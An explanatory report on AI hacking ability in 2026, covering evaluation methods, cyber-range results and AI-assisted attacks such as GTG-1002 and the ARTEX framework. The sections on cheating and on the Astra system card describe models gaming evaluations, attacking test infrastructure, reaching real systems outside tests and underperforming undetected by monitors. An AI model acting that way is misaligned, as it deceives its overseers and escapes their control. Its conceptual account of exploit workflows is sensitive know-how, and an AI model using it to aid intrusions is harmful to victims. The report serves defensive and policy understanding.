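# Cybersecurity readiness for advanced AI, and the gap between public awareness and the threat

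## Threat, readiness and awareness: the basic terms

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who want to spy on them, steal from them or shut them down. For a long time few attackers could do the worst damage, because finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software took rare skill. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made that skill less of a barrier. In April 2026 two UK ministers told business leaders that new AI models were becoming capable of work that used to need scarce experts, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Defenders can use the same models to find and fix those weaknesses first, if they have the staff, money and time.

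Many people in the field think the public and its leaders have not grasped how fast things are changing. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the attackers are, how well the defenders would cope, and what the public and its leaders believe about both.

### An ordinary break-in

An imaginary company sells building supplies and employs 200 people. Its staff log in from home through a gateway, a device that can be reached from the internet and admits anyone with a valid password. Because of a programming mistake, the gateway's login page does not check the length of a username, and an over-long one spills into the part of memory that controls what the device does next. The mistake is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use. If the installer had left the factory password in place, that would also be a vulnerability, and an attacker could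 get in without the programming mistake. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats flaws in both code and configuration as ways for attackers to get in.

The gateway's maker learns of the flaw and issues a patch, a software change that removes it. The company's only IT administrator puts off installing it until the end of the month, because restarting the gateway cuts off everyone working from home. Meanwhile an attacker downloads the same patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic (2026), describes the usual next step, in which the attacker compares the old code with the new and works backwards from the changes to the flaw. The attacker's first attempts only crash the gateway, but being able to crash it on demand proves that the attacker has found the right spot. With more work, the attacker crafts the username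 so that the device runs commands hidden inside it. The attacker now has an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability.

The attacker scans the internet for gateways of that make, finds the company's, and runs the exploit at two in the morning. This first access is limited, because the account that runs the gateway can open only a few files. But one of them contains the backup system's password, which somebody saved there years ago, and the backup system has administrator rights on every server. Over four days the attacker copies the customer records, deletes the backups and encrypts the order database. On the fifth morning the staff find a ransom note and cannot send out the lorries.

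If no password had been exposed, the attacker could have looked for a second vulnerability that would give a limited account full control. Anthropic reports in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview went from limited to full control on its own in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, by chaining several vulnerabilities together.

The attack on the building-supplies company used a flaw that already had a fix. Security staff call such a flaw an N-day, where N is the number of days since it became public. A zero-day is a flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix, usually because the maker does not know of it. Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Zero-days get most of the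 attention, but Xiao and colleagues think N-days are in some ways more dangerous, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a fix 59 days earlier.

Besides patching at once or waiting, the administrator could have limited the gateway to connections from a short list of known addresses for those few weeks, or taken it off the internet altogether. Either step would have been a compensating control, a protection that people use where they cannot install a patch. Compensating controls make a flaw harder to reach but don't remove it. They also tend to be inconvenient, which is one reason people skip them.

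According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for US policymakers, attackers have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to secure every machine and every way in. The briefing predicts that AI will increase this advantage in the near term, because attackers can automate the search for flaws, while defenders who install a patch have to coordinate several teams and avoid breaking anything.

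The asymmetry is strongest at the point of entry. After that, the attacker in the story had to find the password, move between machines and copy a great deal of data over four days, and an alert on any of those steps could have ended the attack. Backups on a disconnected disk would have made the damage much less severe. Detection after entry matters for AI-assisted attacks too. In November 2026, the journalist Alexander Martin reported the NCSC's view that the AI attack tools then in use were noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

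### Models, agents and weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones are released. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) uses "frontier AI" for the most advanced models and links the term directly to their ability to discover vulnerabilities. Frontier models are general-purpose systems, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. This suggests that developers who improve a model's programming will often improve its hacking too, even if they don't intend to.

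An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal on its own. A model by itself only produces text, so a program runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The tools can be simple. In tests on the Firefox browser, Xiao and colleagues gave each model a command line and a text editor, with no internet access, and left it to work out an exploit from the patch. Attackers can get such loops ready-made. Martin describes packages that security professionals built for authorised practice attacks and that criminals now run against real targets.

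Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers use these closed models by sending requests. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025.

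Safeguards limit what users can get a model to do. Some are refusals, which developers train into the model. Others are filters, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers also check who holds an account. Each of these can fail. According to the same assessment, sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, and they can also watch for misuse and close accounts.

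All of that depends on the developer controlling access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no account that the developer can suspend, doesn't have to get past the developer's filters, and can retrain the model to weaken its refusals. In its summary of the 2026 edition of the assessment, the IISD, a sustainable-development institute, singles out open-weight models as the ones whose misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

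### Two security problems

Discussions of AI and cybersecurity often treat two separate problems as one. The first is the use of AI to attack other people, as in the earlier example of the building-supplies company, but with an agent doing the skilled attacker's work. The victims are businesses, hospitals, public bodies and households, and they and the makers of their software have to do most of the defending.

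The other problem is that AI developers can themselves be targets. Thieves may want a model's weights, and competitors may want its abilities without the expense of developing them. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) warned that AI companies based in China were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against US developers. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It copies the model's behaviour without taking its weights, so securing the servers that hold the weights does not stop it.

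Developers can also be the source of an attack without anyone intending it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in security tests during the summer of 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A developer with perfect protection against theft could still have this problem, because the model it needs to contain is already inside its own systems.

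Both problems arise when someone steals the weights of a frontier model. The thief avoids the filters and account checks, which run on the developer's systems, and can train away the model's refusals. The developer cannot cut off access to the stolen copy as it could by closing a customer's account. Running a large model still requires expensive hardware, which limits the threat to states and well-funded groups, at least at first. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives some idea of what a stolen model could do, because AISI ran the tests with the safeguards disabled. If a company sells its best model only to vetted customers, that restriction protects outsiders only as well as the company protects the weights.

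### Threat, readiness and awareness

The threat is what attackers can do and are likely to do, given their tools and aims. A model that can break into a water utility poses little threat if nobody who has it wants to do that, as does a group that wants to but lacks the means. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes the same distinction, judging AI unlikely to change hostile groups' aims but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. Testing a model measures only what attackers could do with it. In September 2026 Martin noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

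Readiness is the ability to prevent, detect, contain and recover from an attack. Tests and outcomes, rather than plans alone, show whether an organisation has it. For example, an organisation that has a backup policy but has never restored a file from backup does not know whether it is ready. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, similarly say that having controls is not enough and that company leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident.

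Awareness is what a particular group knows and believes about the threat. Any claim about awareness has to name the group, because a security team may know much that its board does not. People can underestimate the threat or overestimate it, so someone can be alarmed but badly informed, for example by believing that AI can already break into any computer.

A hypothetical hospital shows how an organization can be well aware of a threat and still not be ready for it. Its director has read every official warning of 2026 and can explain a zero-day to the board. The hospital owns eleven scanners that run an old operating system with known vulnerabilities. Only the manufacturer may change the scanners' software, and it has not yet approved the patches. Replacing the machines would take years of the equipment budget. The director knows the standard advice for cases where a patch would disrupt an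 essential service, which is to apply compensating controls and verify that they work. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from a group of companies, gives the same advice. At this hospital, that would mean moving the scanners to a separate network that only the image archive can reach. But the hospital has two network technicians, both busy until spring, and nobody has checked whether doctors in the emergency department could still open the images after the move.

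This director is fully aware of the threat, but an attacker who gets into the hospital's network tonight will still find eleven weaknesses to exploit. The case is invented, but the obstacles are common. Xiao and colleagues list medical devices among the systems that are slow or difficult to patch, because these systems often have fixed maintenance windows, software that only the vendor can change, or guarantees that they will stay switched on.

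People can also be ready for a threat they are unaware of. Years ago, Firefox's developers designed an update system that downloads security fixes in the background and needs only a restart to apply them, so a user who has never heard of a vulnerability may be better protected against last month's flaws than the hospital is.

Surveys of how worried directors or the public are about AI attacks are weak evidence of whether organisations could survive one. Awareness does improve readiness, because someone has to be persuaded to pay for another technician, but it does so slowly. It doesn't help an organisation that is waiting for a manufacturer to approve a patch.

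The warnings of 2026 came close together. In April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In June the Five Eyes agencies told leaders that they had months to prepare, not years. In August more than 100 companies signed the open letter on cyber defence, according to *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026). On 1 December the UK institute AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network in every completed run.

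## How AI hacking ability is measured and how fast it grows

A model might break into every machine on a test network because it is very skilled or because the machines were unsecured. Testers therefore use small puzzles, collections of real software flaws, and simulated networks. These tests measure different abilities, so people who disagree about how dangerous a model is are sometimes citing different tests. Testers also use the puzzle scores to estimate how fast models are improving.

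### Capture-the-flag tasks

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task, a format that human hackers have long used in competitions. The tester hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, inside a small simulated system. To find it, the model may have to take apart a compiled program or exploit a website to get a file. The model passes if it returns the flag. AISI has 95 of these narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

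Each task covers only one or two skills and is certain to have a way in. A real intruder may not find one, and has to link dozens of steps across several machines.

Reported success rates also depend on the scoring rule. AISI reports the average success rate for a single attempt. OpenAI runs its own capture-the-flag set 16 times and reports "pass@12", roughly the chance that at least one of 12 attempts works. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five would score 20% under AISI's rule and about 93% under OpenAI's (1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93). OpenAI's figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the single-attempt rate is more relevant when a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

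### Time horizons and doubling times

A percentage score stops being informative once models approach 100%, so AISI also converts its results into a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains the method. To find how long each task takes a human, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then ran the models, worked out how their success rate fell as tasks got longer, and found the task length at which each model succeeded 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes, meaning the model would usually finish a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself needs.

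To estimate growth, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models of each period. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, or growth by a factor of about 5.9 a year. A one-hour horizon would reach 8 hours after two years at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

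Small changes in the doubling time therefore have a large effect on annual growth. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, a security adviser gave AISI's figure as four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. If that figure was rounded down from 4.7 months, the rounding raised the annual growth factor by more than a third.

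Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above either trend. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five, so the set can't measure how far above the trend these models are.

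Leaving out any one earlier model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Independent results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on its own software engineering tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

#### The effect of the compute budget

AISI measured all of these horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long the model can keep working. AISI keeps it low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Until recently, AISI found that a larger budget rarely changed the result, because models soon lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failed step. Newer models keep making progress when they are given more tokens.

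AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, found that raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute job to millions for an hour's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones where new models differ most from old ones.

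The estimated speed of progress also depends on the token cap, and so partly on how much money the tester is willing to spend. For models from the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper than a 4.7-month doubling would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the 60% and 4.7-month figures come from slightly different sets of models.

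Progress is also less smooth than a fitted curve. Newer models did worse than the ones they replaced on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. There is good evidence that horizons have been doubling within months rather than years, but much weaker evidence for any particular number of months. AISI warns against treating the curve as a forecast.

### Exploit benchmarks and the dispute over Mythos

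Puzzles are artificial, so other tests use flaws from real software. CyberGym contains 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to write code that crashes the vulnerable program but not the patched version. ExploitBench is harder, with 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It awards points for progress through 16 steps, the last of which is running any code the attacker likes. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, Linux and other programs. It gives no partial credit, but testers switch off the standard protections that make exploits harder to write.

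In all three, the model starts from a known flaw, as the attacker in the building-supplies story did, so they measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack, but not whether it could have found the flaw itself.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score or if the answers appear in their training data. By June 2026 the best models scored above 80% on CyberGym, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and faulty task descriptions limit the practical maximum to about 95%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra got its own code to run on the new set 39.0% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the older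 GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The drop from 100% to 39% suggests that memorised answers can inflate scores on old benchmarks, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The comparison between the two models is better evidence, because both faced the same recent flaws and Astra did more than three times as well.

Saturated tests had already confused the argument over Mythos Preview. When Anthropic restricted the model in April, sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on many benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some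 of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

That index mostly measures exploitation. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for this work at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

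The best evidence for this is curl, a widely used library for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world. After its maintainers had run several AI scanners on it, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. This evidence is limited because curl is only one project and an extreme case. There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. That saves people a lot of checking, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors.

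### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's first two were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In The Last Ones, which imitates an attack on a company, the model has to find its way around, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in 9 milestones, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

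In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. A later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

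| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
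| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs, chance alone could easily explain a rise from 3 successes to 6. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easy targets in some ways. The model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

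### Zero Energy

AISI has since built a series of harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security settings and no planted route in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review the design, as the journalist Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fictional company has separate account systems for its corporate, management and research divisions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the machines run software that looks for malicious behaviour.

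The model starts on a machine connected to the network, but without a company account. Its goal is to recover the password hash of the research division's main administrator, and it gets no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows systems an attacker can often use it in place of the password itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

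The "five hours" in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even a typical run costs far less than a human specialist would earn in the same time.

The models' methods may matter more than their score. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on any earlier range.

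Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as someone with a stolen copy or an equally capable open-weight model could do. Open-weight models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months when AISI compared them in mid-2026.
- Nobody was watching. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to alerts, and the models had many hours to work.
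- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked any patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router settings gave the models a foothold that AISI had not intended. They could send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach its most important servers without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.

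The router mistake is the most serious of these mistakes because it removed a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to test. The runs are good evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network, but poor evidence of whether they can get in from the internet. This should reassure defenders only a little, since intruders often get their first access with just a stolen password.

Other differences may have made the range harder than a real company. It had no staff for an attacker to fool, no forgotten old machines and no cloud services for managing accounts, which most organisations use. AISI also thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

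The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it could still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker if another attempt costs $168.

### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

A model can also get a high score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Typical examples were searching the internet for the solution and attacking the software that runs the test instead of the intended target. When a setup error had made a task impossible, one model tried to break into AISI's own systems from outside.

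Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was little help.

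Cheating could make models look better than they are. AISI has people read the transcripts to catch it, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results include no successful cheating. That assurance seems reasonable for now, but it will be harder to give as runs get longer, and AISI expects that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to spot. Cheating has already significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

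Test scores could also understate what models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in a test without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade the monitors, and it does not report the model doing so of its own accord. Still, this is a reason to trust a low score less than a high one. Breaking into a network without cheating shows that a model is able to do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, have run out of tokens, or not have tried.

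### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Developers use results like these to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find zero-days of every severity level in many well-protected, important real-world systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

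Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the "High" level. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Besides the ExploitBench scores, OpenAI relied on expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file and escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain such damage. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control. During the benchmark of recent V8 flaws, it came across two more previously unknown flaws and used them too.

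This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in well-protected software. Outsiders will find it harder to judge from one browser and one operating system whether it can do so in "many" important systems. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but withholding them leaves the public relying largely on the company's own assessment.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, published a more reserved assessment in September. Its FrontierCyber test uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, so it covers some of the discovery work that the exploit benchmarks leave out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. But neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite",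 and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Astra did better on the "Hard" challenges (39%) than on the "Medium" ones (30%). Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, so people's predictions are evidently not a reliable guide to how well a model will do. This makes the "Elite" result less reassuring.

Less than three months later, GPT-6 Astra, the model Irregular had tested, broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. Both findings can be true because the targets differed. Irregular's challenges used commercial products, some of which specialist security teams have worked on for years. A company network combines products, accounts and settings, and an attacker can look for a mistake in how they fit together. Zero Energy was also missing some of its protections. The December result is therefore a good reason to stop assuming that a carefully configured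 network will keep such a model out, but it does not show that Astra can break into any well-protected product.

Zero Energy is closer to OpenAI's second route to "Critical", since the models received only a goal and had to work out the attack themselves. It could not test whether they would have avoided detection. In Irregular's separate evasion tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%, whereas the number of FrontierCyber challenges solved more than doubled between the two models.

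## What attackers have done with AI so far

Evidence of how attackers use AI comes mostly from AI developers, who can monitor their own customers, and from government agencies that help after a break-in. Neither group sees everything. Up to the summer of 2026, developers and agencies mostly described people using AI to prepare attacks. Since the autumn, agencies in several countries have described AI agents that carry out much of the attack themselves.

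### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it labels GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into government bodies and critical infrastructure (essential services such as power and water) in several countries. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the group connected the agent to freely available security-testing tools, and the agent ran them itself instead of advising a person on what to type. The agent explored the victims' systems, collected login secrets, used them to move further in, and gathered tens of thousands of internal records. It adapted when it found unexpected systems. People set the overall direction, and a person directed the final download of the data.

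Anthropic could follow the operation in this much detail because the agent ran on the company's own model. The developer still cannot see what attackers do with other tools or what they later do with the stolen data.

### 832 banned accounts

To see how attackers use AI beyond a single case, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 "tactics", which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting in or stealing passwords.

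Between them, the accounts used AI for all 14 tactics, but they used it much more to prepare attacks than to move around inside a victim's network:

| What the attackers used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software or building other tools | 69% |
| Disguising malicious files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling security software | 54.9% |
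| Moving from machine to machine | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, the use of AI to look for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use to build tools fell by 12%. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so the people who got the most out of the model were often not the most skilled.

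Limits in the data weaken the evidence for a rise in risk. Anthropic chose accounts whose records were detailed enough to classify, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Claude itself graded the attackers' skill. A banned account shows that somebody tried to misuse the model, but often doesn't show whether an attack succeeded. The sample also leaves out everyone who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model or avoided detection, so it is poor evidence of how many attackers use AI, though it is good evidence of what they ask for.

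ATT&CK also has no entry for an agent linking techniques together and deciding what to do next, so an investigator who recorded only the techniques would miss what was new about GTG-1002. That ability made GTG-1002 dangerous. It got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

### January to September 2026

In early 2026 the International AI Safety Report stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, meaning one that an AI carries out from start to finish. People directed the GTG-1002 campaign, so it was not fully autonomous. In June the Five Eyes agencies said they had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary of their statement by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

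Three months later, Martin still found no rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. That gave some reason to think the warnings were premature, though attacks can take months to become public. The FBI later found that attackers had been using one AI tool since at least August, and the European Commission took four weeks to confirm an attack it had detected in October. The number of patches is also a poor guide to what attackers are doing, since it can rise simply because software makers are using AI to search their own code.

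### The spread of attack frameworks

In the autumn, agencies began to warn about "agentic offensive frameworks", their term for ready-made packages that run a model as a hacking agent. They most often name ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published for free in July or August 2026 (accounts differ). The engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and later withdrew the code, but copies and a commercial version remained available (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

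Australia's cyber security agency was among the first to warn about AI-powered attacks. In late October it said that AI was helping criminals and state-backed hackers exploit vulnerabilities faster, according to Euronews' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI-powered cyberattacks. Here’s what’s driving them* (2026).

The FBI followed on 13 November with an alert about ARTEX, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attackers had used the tool worldwide against banks, government bodies, healthcare, energy companies and others. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, so an attack that starts at midnight can be well advanced before anyone arrives at work. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Others compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT management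 company, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer systems that depended on it, a figure that includes any failed attempts.

These cases involve both states and criminals. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. Amazon described China-linked groups that stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for the models that searched for more keys. The security company CrowdStrike linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group called Vapor Panda, which also used ARTEX, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

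ARTEX can run on almost any model, including Claude and GPT, but the most common models on servers that attackers controlled were Chinese, mainly from DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are capable and cheap, and they rarely refuse, but they are not the frontier models that broke into AISI's hardest test network. The autumn attacks therefore show what people can do with a cheap model and a good framework, but give little idea of what the same people could do with a frontier model.

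#### The European Commission

The best-known victim is the European Commission. It detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico broke the story, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission taking several services offline as a precaution. The Commission found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff in general and knew of no ransom demand, but its investigation was still open. This was the first attack with an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

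The Commission's spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools but did not name any. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), an unnamed EU official told Politico that the EU institutions' own security team had identified the tool as ARTEX. The use of AI is therefore well established, but which tool the attackers used is less certain, and it is unclear how much of the attack the tool carried out.

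#### Warnings from November and December

In a 24 November blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents involving the frameworks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold that a person or an agent could use later.

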